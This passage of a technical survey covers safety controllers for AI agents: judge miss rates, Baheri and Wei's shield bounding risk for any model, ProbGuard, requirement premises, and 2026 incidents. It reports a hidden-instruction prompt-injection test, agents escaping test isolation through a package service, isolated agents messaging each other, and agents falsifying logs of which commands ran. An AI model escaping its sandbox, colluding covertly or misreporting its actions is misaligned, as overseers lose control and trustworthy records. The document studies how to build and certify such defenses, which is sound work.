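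Independent tests have produced much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. According to besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the miss rate was 81.0% and the false-block rate 19.8% over 253 actions, partly because 93 of the actions never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the others. These rates don't contradict the company's own, because an everyday mix of tasks would contain fewer ambiguous requests.

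Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on their 102 tasks that include a harmful tool, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. When they replaced the classifier's procedure with CAPER, their sandbox system, and kept the same agent and judging model, harm fell to 6.9% of the tasks and the share of harmless twins blocked fell to 2.0%.

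## Bounding the risk for any model behind the controller

A judge's miss rate depends on what the model proposes, so a company that replaces the model has to measure the rate again. A guarantee that depended only on which calls the controller permits and how the environment responds to them would hold for every model, even one that an attacker has taken over. Baheri and Wei derive such a guarantee in an October 2026 preprint. They build a controller from an agent's logs and bound the probability that any model behind it causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps.

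### Shields in reinforcement learning

The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and will sooner or later try something harmful. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a shield between the program and its environment. They compute the shield beforehand from a safety rule and a rough finite model of the environment. The calculation is a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and the shield permits only actions after which the program can still avoid harm. In one example, a 100-litre tank has a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the program from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

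Like Wonham and Ramadge's procedure, this one looks ahead for situations in which a violation can no longer be prevented. It doesn't depend on how the learning program works, so the same shield works for any program. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than necessary, given the model of the environment. If the real tank fills faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

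A shield that must rule out all harm is too strict when every available action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. With their setting δ = 0.5, the shield permits an action if it is at most twice as risky as the safest. But this doesn't limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which the shield accepts each of two actions, and together they exceed the permitted risk. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results.)

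Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always keep risk within a tolerated level while interfering minimally. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent into one of two rooms, each offering a safe action and one that certainly causes harm, and the overall risk may be at most 50%. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both causes harm every time. The shield observes only the room the agent enters, so it can't tell what the agent would have done in the other. If it permits the harmful action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that complied. A gate can be both sound and transparent for the exact safety rules in Ray's theorem, but this isn't always possible when the rule allows a risk between 0 and 100%.

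*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having the agent divide its remaining risk budget among the possible outcomes before it acts. The method estimates the environment's probabilities from samples, as ranges, and its shield admits exactly those agents that are safe for every probability in the ranges. However, the shield has to remember the remaining budget, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so it isn't a finite-state controller. A language model that proposes one call at a time also doesn't provide the division of the budget that the shield needs. Baheri and Wei use a simpler shield, with a fixed list of permitted calls for each state, and don't try to admit every safe agent.

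### Four assumptions

Baheri and Wei map each history to a state made of yes-or-no facts, as described earlier, and sort calls into a finite number of types. One type, HALT, ends the task and hands over to a person. They make four assumptions:

1. The current state and the type of call are enough to predict the next state. The rest of the history doesn't change the probabilities.
2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there.
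3. Stopping is always possible and safe.
4. The environment doesn't react to who acts. The same type of call in the same state has the same chance of each result, whichever model proposes it.

The first assumption is only about how the environment responds, so the model may use the whole transcript, choose at random or follow an attacker's instructions. The third assumption fails when stopping does damage, as with the rent payment due tonight.

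The fourth is demanding for tools with open-ended arguments. If `run_command` is a single type, the logs contain the results of the commands that one model wrote, and another model may write very different commands. To share a type here, two calls must pass the merging test and also have the same chance of each result. Baheri and Wei therefore require the type or the state to record every argument that matters, such as a file's path.

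### The worst possible model

Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more steps that any model can cause from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if the agent has stopped. For every other state, V₀(s) is 0, and

V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

Here D(s) is the set of calls permitted in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The formula computes the later risk of each permitted call and takes the largest. Even a model with perfect memory can't exceed this risk, because the history doesn't help predict the next state once s and a are known, and the formula already uses the most harmful permitted call at every step.

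Suppose the office assistant can email a staff mailing list, and after a confidential read each such email has a 1% chance of reaching an outsider. If this is the riskiest permitted call in Exposed, then

V_k(Exposed) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × V_{k−1}(Exposed)

This gives a risk of 1% for one step and 1.99% for two. Starting from Clean, the worst model reads the contract first and then emails the list at every remaining step. Over ten steps, its risk is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%, which is the maximum for any model, however capable.

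### Replacing known probabilities with logs

In practice, the company doesn't know that the chance is 1% and has to estimate it. For each pair of a state and a call type, which Baheri and Wei call a row, they count how often each next state followed. They then form a confidence set, which contains every probability distribution close enough to the observed frequencies. To measure the distance between two distributions, they add up the differences in probability over all next states. The set's radius is

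β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / δ ) )

where n is the number of observations in the row, m the number of possible next states, R the number of rows, and δ the acceptable chance that at least one set misses the true distribution. With two possible next states, 96 rows, 4,000 observations per row and δ = 5%, the calculation is:

- (2² − 2) × 96 / 0.05 = 3,840
- ln 3,840 ≈ 8.25
- β ≈ √(0.0005 × 8.25) ≈ 0.064

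Raising the probability of one outcome lowers that of the other by the same amount, so a radius of 0.064 allows a shift of 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The recursion now takes the worst case over these distributions as well:

V̄_k(s) = max over a in D(s), and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · V̄_{k−1}(s′)

C(s, a) is the confidence set for the row. If 1% of the logged emails to the mailing list had leaked, the formula would use a leak probability of 4.2%, and the ten-step bound would rise from 8.6% to about 32%. With a hundred times as many observations, the radius would shrink to a tenth and the bound would be about 11%.

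Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the true risk is at most V̄ for every model behind the shield. The proof requires a complete list of possible next states for each row. The list can include states that can't occur, though they may loosen the bound, but the proof fails if a possible state is missing. The company must therefore know every possible result of a call, but not how often each one occurs.

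The company must also fix n before it examines the logs. Otherwise, the results could influence the sample size, for example when an agent repeats a search until it succeeds. Baheri and Wei use the first n observations in each row and discard the rest. If a row has fewer than n, its confidence set contains every distribution over the listed next states. A call that never appears in the logs is therefore treated as certain to cause harm if harm is one of its listed next states.

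A program constructs the shield by starting with all calls permitted and forbidding one call in one state at a time until the bound is within the company's risk budget. It gives priority to forbidding calls that the task rarely needs and whose removal greatly reduces the risk. If nothing else brings the bound within the budget, it permits only HALT. The company can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it, because the confidence sets don't depend on which calls the shield permits.

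### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the bound on a grid of 49 cells where they knew the true probabilities. The nine central cells were unsafe, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. They generated 100 independent sets of 12,000 logged runs and built a shield from each. The true worst-case risk was within the bound all 100 times. On average, the bound was 7.4% and the true risk was 0.8%, so the method was very cautious. Much of the caution comes from discarding surplus observations. In one test, the shield forbade 50.5% of the relevant pairs of states and moves, compared with 25.5% when it used all the data.

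The second environment was a small simulated file system. Its state recorded whether the agent was in a protected directory, had permission to write, had received confirmation and had issued a destructive call. The agent could read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt. The 16 possible states and six calls gave 96 state-call pairs. The agent's task was to change a production file after getting confirmation. Harm occurred if the agent gave itself access to production without confirmation and then wrote or deleted something there, or if it deleted something elsewhere and then sent data out.

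The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each against an adversary that chose the most harmful permitted calls:

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
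| Observed frequencies taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

Two shields had certificates of zero risk but failed every time. One treated any harm absent from the logs as impossible. The other's certificate was correct for the scripted agent but didn't apply to the adversary. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade only about four of the 96 pairs, and the scripted agent still completed 99% of its tasks.

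The certified risk of zero also suggests that the guarantee depends mainly on the list of what each call can do, and little on the statistics. If a permitted call could lead to harm, the confidence set would allow some probability of harm even if none appeared in the logs, about 3.2 percentage points with 4,000 observations and two possible next states. The few prohibitions therefore seem to have blocked every path to harm, as an ordinary controller for a safety property would.

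Baheri and Wei then put seven agents behind one shield built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent itself, and the others used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, each at two settings for randomness. Each agent ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. After a refusal, the agent could try again, but a fourth refusal in a row ended the episode. These are the results for the scripted agent and for the models at the setting without randomness:

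| Agent | Unsafe episodes, without → with shield | Successful episodes, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% |

None of the seven agents caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes with the shield. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because the shield blocked its frequent attempts to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the software asked again, the model got the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always began with the same forbidden call and never completed the task. The 7-billion-parameter model carried out 31 of the 39 attacks without the shield. The shield blocked only the 39 deletions that the attacker wanted, and the model completed as many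 tasks as it did without the shield.

The experiment supports the claim that one shield can serve several models, but only on a very small scale. The models are much smaller than those in the coding agents described earlier, and Baheri and Wei designed the file system themselves. The language models replied with only the name of a tool, so their action space consisted of a few words. The experiment didn't test whether a company can sort open-ended commands into types that meet the fourth assumption.

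### What if the history matters?

The first assumption fails if the state omits something that affects the result of a call. Suppose the logged assistant never changed the staff mailing list, and 1% of its emails to the list leaked. Another model adds Lee, the client, to the list, reads the contract and emails a summary to the list. This email is certain to leak, but the controller is in Exposed whether or not the list has changed, so the bound still uses a risk of a few percent. The company could fix this by recording in the state whether the assistant has changed the list, but only if someone thinks of it.

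Baheri and Wei calculate the cost of a smaller dependence on history. Let η be the largest distance between the distributions of the next state after any two histories that share a state and are followed by the same type of call. Over T steps, the bound rises by at most

Tη/2

For ten steps and η = 0.02, this added term is 10 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.10, twice the file-system experiment's risk budget of 0.05, although the history shifts the probabilities by only one percentage point at each step. Staying within the budget would require η to be at most 0.01, even if the original bound were zero.

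The actual increase can be smaller than Tη/2, and the company can rerun the recursion with a radius of β + η in place of β. For example, the bound stays at zero if no permitted call can lead to harm. This calculation still assumes that the list of possible next states is complete for every history. If that list omitted the leak in the mailing-list example, the bound would be wrong for any η.

The logs can reveal some failures of the first assumption. Baheri and Wei tested whether what follows a given state and call depends on the state before it. It should not if the current state contains everything relevant. In the file system, they found no significant difference in any of the 15 rows with enough data. They then deleted the fact "has received confirmation" from the state, and the test detected the omission by finding a difference in four of seven rows.

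Passing the test doesn't prove that the state is adequate. The test covers only rows with enough observations, and the logs contained no harmful sequences. It also looks back only one state, so it can miss the effect of something that happened ten calls ago. Looking further back quickly leaves too few observations per row. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous call into account on the grid, the number of rows they could test fell from 160 to zero.

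Random variation can also hide an important dependence. In the complete file system, the largest measured distance was 0.08, while shuffling the data produced distances of up to about 0.20. The measured distance is therefore consistent with no dependence on history, but a true η of 0.02 would be hard to detect in this much noise. If the company used 0.08 as η, the surcharge would be 0.40. Baheri and Wei describe η as a tolerance that the company has to declare, since the logs can't establish its maximum over all histories. They also advise keeping separate logs for certification if the company changes the state in response to the test.

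### Predicting what one agent will do

A company can also estimate how likely its own agent is to cause harm, instead of bounding the risk for every model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that makes such an estimate. It also reduces the situation to yes-or-no facts, but it learns only how often one state follows another, without separating the agent's choices from the environment's responses. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will remain safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

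One example in the ProbGuard paper is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule-based monitor that reacts only at the deadline may act too late to bring the robot back. ProbGuard can step in earlier, when the robot enters a state from which its past runs often ended badly.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini:

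| Response when the estimated chance of staying safe is below 90% | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Wang and colleagues learned each model of the agent's behaviour from 30 recorded runs. They calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, so these results are evidence of usefulness but don't provide that guarantee. They say a primary threat to their results is the assumption that the future depends only on the current state.

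This assumption is stronger for ProbGuard than for Baheri and Wei's shield, because it also covers the agent's choices. A language model's next call may depend on any sentence in its transcript. The shield's bound allows for this by assuming the worst permitted choice, but ProbGuard's estimate would be wrong if the state omitted the relevant sentence. ProbGuard also needs new recordings for each new model, since a different model may behave differently in the same state. If the recorded runs contained no warnings, the estimate may also be wrong for the original model after it receives one.

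In return, the predicted risk can be much lower. If the assistant normally sends one email to the staff list after reading a contract, its risk in the mailing-list example is about 1%, while the bound for the worst model is 8.6% even when calculated from the true probabilities. The lower figure is more useful for planning ordinary work, but it doesn't cover a hidden instruction that makes the assistant email the list nine times.

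A company could use both methods by running the predictor behind a certified shield. The predictor could then stop the agent early or warn it, but the agent could still execute only calls the shield permits. As long as the shield's assumptions hold, a bad prediction could prevent useful work but could not raise the risk above the bound.

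## When a safe state means a safe effect in the world

The risk bound in the previous section and the proofs before it describe the controller's states. The company wants to know whether a client has received the contract, or whether Lee has received more than 500 euros. A short proof connects the states to these effects, but most of its premises concern mail servers, banks and file systems, and nobody can establish those premises by studying the controller alone.

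### From states to effects

Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be the successive situations in the world while the assistant works. A situation includes everything relevant outside the controller, such as the files, the model's context, the emails already sent and the payments already made. Let H be the set of harmful situations. For Rule 1, these are the situations in which the assistant has sent something outside the company after reading something confidential.

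The controller's table has only the states Clean and Exposed, so we add a third, Leaked, and mark it unsafe. A map α assigns a state to every situation: Leaked if the situation is in H, Exposed if the assistant has read a confidential file but has sent nothing outside since, and Clean otherwise. The controller blocks outside sends in Exposed, so no permitted transition leads to Leaked.

The result needs four premises:

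- Start: the controller begins in the state α(w₀).
- Matching: whenever the world goes from a situation w to a situation w′, the controller makes a permitted transition from α(w) to α(w′). Staying in the same state can count as a transition.
- Harm: if w is in H, then α(w) is an unsafe state.
- Machine: no sequence of permitted transitions leads from the starting state to an unsafe state.

It follows that no situation wᵢ is in H.

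We prove by induction that after i steps the controller is in the state α(wᵢ) and has reached it through permitted transitions. For i = 0, this is the Start premise. Suppose the claim holds after i steps, and the world then goes from wᵢ to wᵢ₊₁. By Matching, the controller makes a permitted transition from α(wᵢ) to α(wᵢ₊₁), so the claim also holds after i + 1 steps. By the Machine premise, then, none of the states α(wᵢ) is unsafe. If some wᵢ were in H, the Harm premise would make α(wᵢ) unsafe, so no wᵢ is in H.

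Matching has to cover more than messages sent outside. Reading the contract harms nobody, but it determines whether the next email does, so the controller must record it. Reading the canteen menu does no harm and doesn't affect whether the next email will, so the controller matches it by staying in the same state.

The map α may be more cautious than necessary. If the company counts every file search as a confidential read, α maps some situations to Exposed even though the assistant has read nothing confidential. The premises still hold, and the company only loses some useful work. Baheri and Wei prove their risk bound by a similar induction, with probabilities in place of safe and unsafe.

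### What happens without each premise

Suppose the company starts the controller in Clean, but the assistant has a notes file from last week that quotes the contract. Start is false, because the correct state is already Exposed. The assistant can email the quotation to Lee as its first action, and the controller will treat this as an ordinary email sent in the Clean state.

Matching fails in the opening section's example, where a command uploads the summary to a file-sharing site and the controller classifies it as "any other call". The world enters a harmful situation while the controller stays in Exposed. One unmatched step breaks the induction, however many calls the controller has handled correctly, and from then on the controller's state is no longer evidence about the world.

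Suppose the assistant emails the salary list to Anna, a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. If the company regards this as harmful, H must include it, but α maps the situation to Exposed. The controller has tracked everything it was built to track, and the induction still holds. Only the last step of the proof fails, because the Harm premise is false.

The Machine premise fails if the table permits a path to Leaked, and it is the only premise an engineer can check from the table alone. The scheduled email from an earlier section, which the mail server sends after the assistant has read the contract, opens such a path unless the controller has a state for that email.

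A false premise doesn't always lead to harm. A company may have an unmonitored upload route for years without the assistant using it, but the proof gives no reason to expect that to continue.

### Assumptions about the environment

Software engineers meet the same problem when they write requirements. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, meaning the world outside the machine that someone is going to build. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Zave and Jackson developed a framework that connects the two. Its central formula is commonly written as

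D, S ⊢ R

The domain assumptions D and the specification S together entail the requirement R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, part of a university course.

For Rule 1, R is that the assistant sends nothing outside the company after a confidential read. S might be that the controller, once in Exposed, blocks every `send_email` call whose address doesn't end in `firm.example`. S doesn't entail R, because it doesn't connect addresses to the people who receive the mail. D has to supply that connection:

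- The controller enters Exposed at every confidential read.
- The assistant can send things out only through `send_email`.
- Mail to an address ending in `firm.example` reaches only employees.

With these assumptions, R follows. If the mailing list `project-x@firm.example` includes a client, the last assumption is false, and the summary can go to the client even though the controller meets its specification.

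The assumptions must also be consistent. If D contained both the claim about `firm.example` addresses and the fact that the client is on the list, it would be contradictory and would therefore entail every requirement. A proof checker would accept the resulting proofs even though they guaranteed nothing.

Some of the connection to the world can't be formal. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which summarises Zave and Jackson's vocabulary, defines a designation as an informal description of what a formal term means in the environment. The predicate "confidential" needs one, such as "a document whose disclosure would damage the company or break a promise to a client". Someone has to look at the documents to find out whether the list of confidential paths fits this description.

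### Six checks

A company can turn the premises into six checks:

1. Every action that can cause the harm passes through the controller (complete mediation).
2. The predicates classify files and actions correctly.
3. Each tool does what its description says.
4. The facts behind a verdict are still true when the action takes effect.
5. Permitted actions don't combine into harm.
6. The states can express the harm the company wants to prevent.

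The check on harm concerns the Harm premise, and the others mainly concern Matching.

#### Complete mediation

Schneider notes that his two-state automaton works only if its predicate for sending covers every way to send a message. He writes that "all must be identified and included in the definition of Send". The predicate for reading files must likewise cover every way to read a file.

The obligation about reading is easier to forget. If a search preview displays the contract's first page and nobody has counted that as a read, the controller stays in Clean. This has the same lasting effect as a judge mislabeling the contract.

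It is better for a company to check mediation by starting from the effect than from its list of tools, because the list won't include routes its engineers didn't think of. For Rule 1, this means listing every way data can leave the machine, including web requests, synchronised folders and print services, and confirming that each route is either closed or passes through the controller. A sandbox without network access closes many of these routes at once, but the services that programs inside it can still reach need particular attention.

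Schneider also requires that the program be unable to change the automaton's state or its transitions. If `run_command` can edit the file where the controller stores Lee's total, the controller can't reliably enforce Rule 2, even if every transfer passes through it. Mechanisms commonly save time by filtering out steps that would never change the automaton's state, but Schneider warns that a program that corrupts this filter can get around the whole mechanism, so the filter needs the same protection as the controller.

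#### Labels, tools and facts

A file's label doesn't protect its text once the assistant copies that text to an unlabelled file. Suppose the company lists `contracts/draft.docx` as confidential, and the assistant copies its text to `notes/todo.txt`. A new session that opens the notes file stays in Clean because the path isn't on the list. The copy should inherit the label, as it does in Tether, the monitor that labels files by worst case. The company can also treat every unlabelled file as confidential, which keeps the controller sound but blocks more work. Inspecting a random sample of files can help estimate how often labels are wrong, but it can't show that none are.

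A tool can differ from its description in ways that matter to one rule but not to another. The controller for Rule 2 relies on `transfer(to, 500)` paying 500 euros once. If the bank's software interprets the amount in the currency of the sending account, the same call might pay 500 pounds. If the software automatically retries after a lost connection, one call can produce two payments, and the controller counts only one. In both cases the call passes through the controller with correct arguments, so only tests of the tool, or a binding description from the bank, can reveal the problem.

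The facts that the controller checks can change before an action takes effect. Suppose the assistant proposes a transfer of 500 euros to Lee at 11:59 p.m. on Monday. The controller allows it and adds it to Monday's total, but the bank makes the payment on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, the new day's total is still zero, so the controller allows another 500 euros, and Lee receives 1,000 euros in one day. Under Rule 1, an address that reached only employees when the controller checked it may reach a client by the time a delayed email goes out.

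The company can narrow this gap by checking payments closer to where they take effect. If the bank enforced a daily limit for each recipient, the limit would apply to payments as the bank made them. The company would still have to trust the bank, but it wouldn't need assumptions about delays, retries or the controller's clock.

The same problem occurs over longer periods. Baheri and Wei claim that their certificate remains valid after a change of model only if the environment, the interface, the permissions, the abstraction and the notion of harm stay the same. An administrator who adds a tool or changes who can read a shared folder may therefore invalidate the certificate without changing the controller.

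#### Actions that combine into harm

Suppose the company runs two assistants, each with its own controller and its own counter for Lee. If t₁ and t₂ are the amounts the two have paid him today, the controllers guarantee that

t₁ ≤ 500 and t₂ ≤ 500

This implies only that t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1,000. Each assistant can pay Lee 500 euros without either controller making a mistake, and Lee then has twice the cap. In the proof's terms, each assistant's payment is a step in the world with no matching step in the other controller's machine.

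Schneider's result from an earlier section doesn't help here. Several monitors running together do enforce all their rules, but these rules are "this assistant pays Lee at most 500" and "that assistant pays Lee at most 500", which together are weaker than Rule 2.

A shared counter fixes the problem only if each controller checks and updates it in a single step. Suppose Lee's total is 300 euros and both assistants propose a transfer of 150. If both controllers read the total before either changes it, each calculates 450 and allows its payment, and Lee receives 600. The company could instead give each assistant a fixed allowance of 250 euros for each recipient. This needs no communication between the controllers, but it blocks a single payment of 300 that Rule 2 would permit.

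Rule 1 has the same weakness. One assistant reads the contract and saves a summary in a shared folder. Its controller allows this because nothing has left the company. The other assistant, still in the Clean state, opens the summary and sends it to Lee. To prevent this, the controllers need a label on the summary or a shared state.

#### Harm that the states cannot express

Rule 2 limits what one recipient can get in a day. If the rule is meant to limit losses from fraud, counters for individual recipients aren't enough. An attacker who controls the assistant could steal 50,000 euros without breaking the rule by having it pay 500 euros to each of 100 accounts. The company would also need a counter for the total paid to all recipients.

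Rule 1 allows the assistant to send Anna a summary of the contract, but Anna might then forward it to Lee, the client. If she does, the client has the summary even though the assistant followed the rule. Whether this is a problem depends on why the company wrote the rule. It isn't one if the company trusts Anna to decide whether to share the summary.

Schneider suggests running a formal policy on scenarios to see whether it gives the expected results. People who know the business could describe harmful events in ordinary language, without looking at the controller's table. An engineer would then run each event through the controller. If a harmful event leaves the controller in a safe state, the controller needs another fact or counter, or the company has to state openly that the controller doesn't cover that harm.

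### Restored checkpoints

Software for agents can save a checkpoint, a copy of the current execution, and return to it later, for instance to try another approach. Restoring the checkpoint returns the agent to that earlier state, but it doesn't recall emails or refund payments. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so software that relied on it might request the approval again or buy from L as well.

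When software restores an agent to an earlier checkpoint, whether the controller's state should be restored too depends on what that state describes. Lee's total under Rule 2 describes money that has left the company. If the assistant pays him 500 euros and the software then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, restoring the counter would allow another 500, so the counter must keep its value. Exposed describes what the assistant may know, so the controller can return to Clean if the restore removes the contract's content from everything the assistant can read, including its notes. If the software merges two branches of work and the assistant read the contract in one of them, the merged branch must be Exposed.

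In Zheng and colleagues' design, trusted software keeps a record that the agent can't modify and uses it to determine what may happen after a restore. When a restored call refers to an action that the software has already authorised, the call reuses that authorisation instead of creating a new one. A list of past calls isn't enough, because a restored call with the text "approve purchase 42" could be repeating the old approval or asking for another. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite verdicts if they differ in which call refers to which action.

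This definition of safety also requires that the agent can still achieve every result the task needs. Two plans can each satisfy the policy even when no workflow can safely keep both available. In one example, the normal plan for releasing software is to get approval and then deploy, while the emergency plan is to deploy and then file a report. The policy allows both plans but forbids approval after deployment. If the agent deploys first, it can finish the normal plan only by getting approval afterward, which is forbidden. Blocking deployment before approval would make the emergency plan impossible. The checking program therefore rejects a workflow that has to keep both plans available.

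The paper includes machine-checked proofs of the finite checker, but its model assumes that every tool call passes through the trusted software. If the assistant paid Lee without going through the controller, the payment wouldn't be in the record, so no check after a restore could take it into account.

### Failed assumptions in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests reached the public internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, isolated environments and network controls were the safeguards around the agents. OpenAI had switched off some other safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incident didn't test a finite-state controller, but the isolation depended on several of the same assumptions as such a controller does.

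Complete mediation failed. The agents needed software packages, and OpenAI provided them through an internal service so that the test environments didn't have to contact public sites directly. The service was meant to be a point of control, but its exploitable flaws made it the agents' main way out. OpenAI found an administrator-level compromise of the service on 5 July and blocked the vulnerable parts over the next day. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents began to get out through a different, previously unknown flaw. Closing the known routes was therefore not enough to establish mediation. OpenAI also warns that a guarantee established once doesn't last, since several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap.

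The agents combined permitted actions to communicate with one another, which was forbidden. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Using the main message board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A controller that classified each request to the package service as "install software" could not have kept the agents apart without another class or a different service.

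METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found that the record of actions was sometimes wrong. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made it look in some places as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, since a log can accurately preserve what an agent submitted and still be wrong about what ran. A controller needs an accurate record of what ran, because Matching requires its input to correspond to the action that takes place.

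The incidents reported in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had a simpler cause. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests that a partner company had built. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the prompts stated a domain assumption that was false from the start.

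One of these tests also shows that a name chosen for a simulated scenario can refer to something else on the open internet. The partner had invented a target company whose name was also the domain name of a real website. In four runs, the model had difficulty reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead.

Anthropic's search for such cases had the same kind of problem. It first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic later reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

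In the later assessment, Anthropic also withdraws part of its earlier explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly stated that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own claims about what the models believed should have been weaker. This changes how we should judge the models, but the failed assumption about the environment is the same. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and isolation doesn't depend on what a model believes.

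The assessment also describes Anthropic's tests of new monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A controller that took "this is a test system" from that reasoning would have had false information in its state.

### Can anyone establish the premises?

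People doubted that a proof could guarantee a program's effects in the world long before language-model agents existed. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) concluded that proving missile-warning programs correct wouldn't rule out a catastrophic accident. One of his examples is an American early-warning system that reported a moonrise as a massive missile attack in 1960, as Ladkin recounts in *Limiting Program Verification*.

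Smith argues that a proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and that both are based on a model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, a program can treat every large radar echo from above the horizon as an attack and still meet its specification. No proof about the program and the specification can show that the model fits the world.

Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine that obeys certain axioms. Whether a physical computer obeys them is an empirical question, and observation can't answer it with certainty. He concluded that verification could never be completely reliable for programs running on real machines. The article provoked an angry exchange in *Communications of the ACM*, where it appeared. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that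 he had misrepresented the practice and aims of verification.

A good reply to both Smith and Fetzer is that a proof with assumptions is still worth having. It rules out every violation that would require the program to depart from its specification, and it leaves people a list of assumptions to check. The experiments with *LEANGUARD*, the formally verified policy checker, fit this reply, because the remaining real violations had causes outside its proof. But Smith and Fetzer are still right on the main point, since the proof didn't prevent those violations.

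Leveson studies accidents in systems that depend on software. In a column quoted by egdaylight, she attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. She also writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that complete discrete models of complex physical systems don't exist.

Much the same disagreement continues over proposals for "guaranteed safe AI". In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the world model belongs to D and the acceptable effects are R.

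In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world they describe. He argues that for the threats that matter most, such as the effects of a new molecule on the human body, we lack both adequate models and precise enough data about the starting conditions. Better proof techniques wouldn't provide those models or data.

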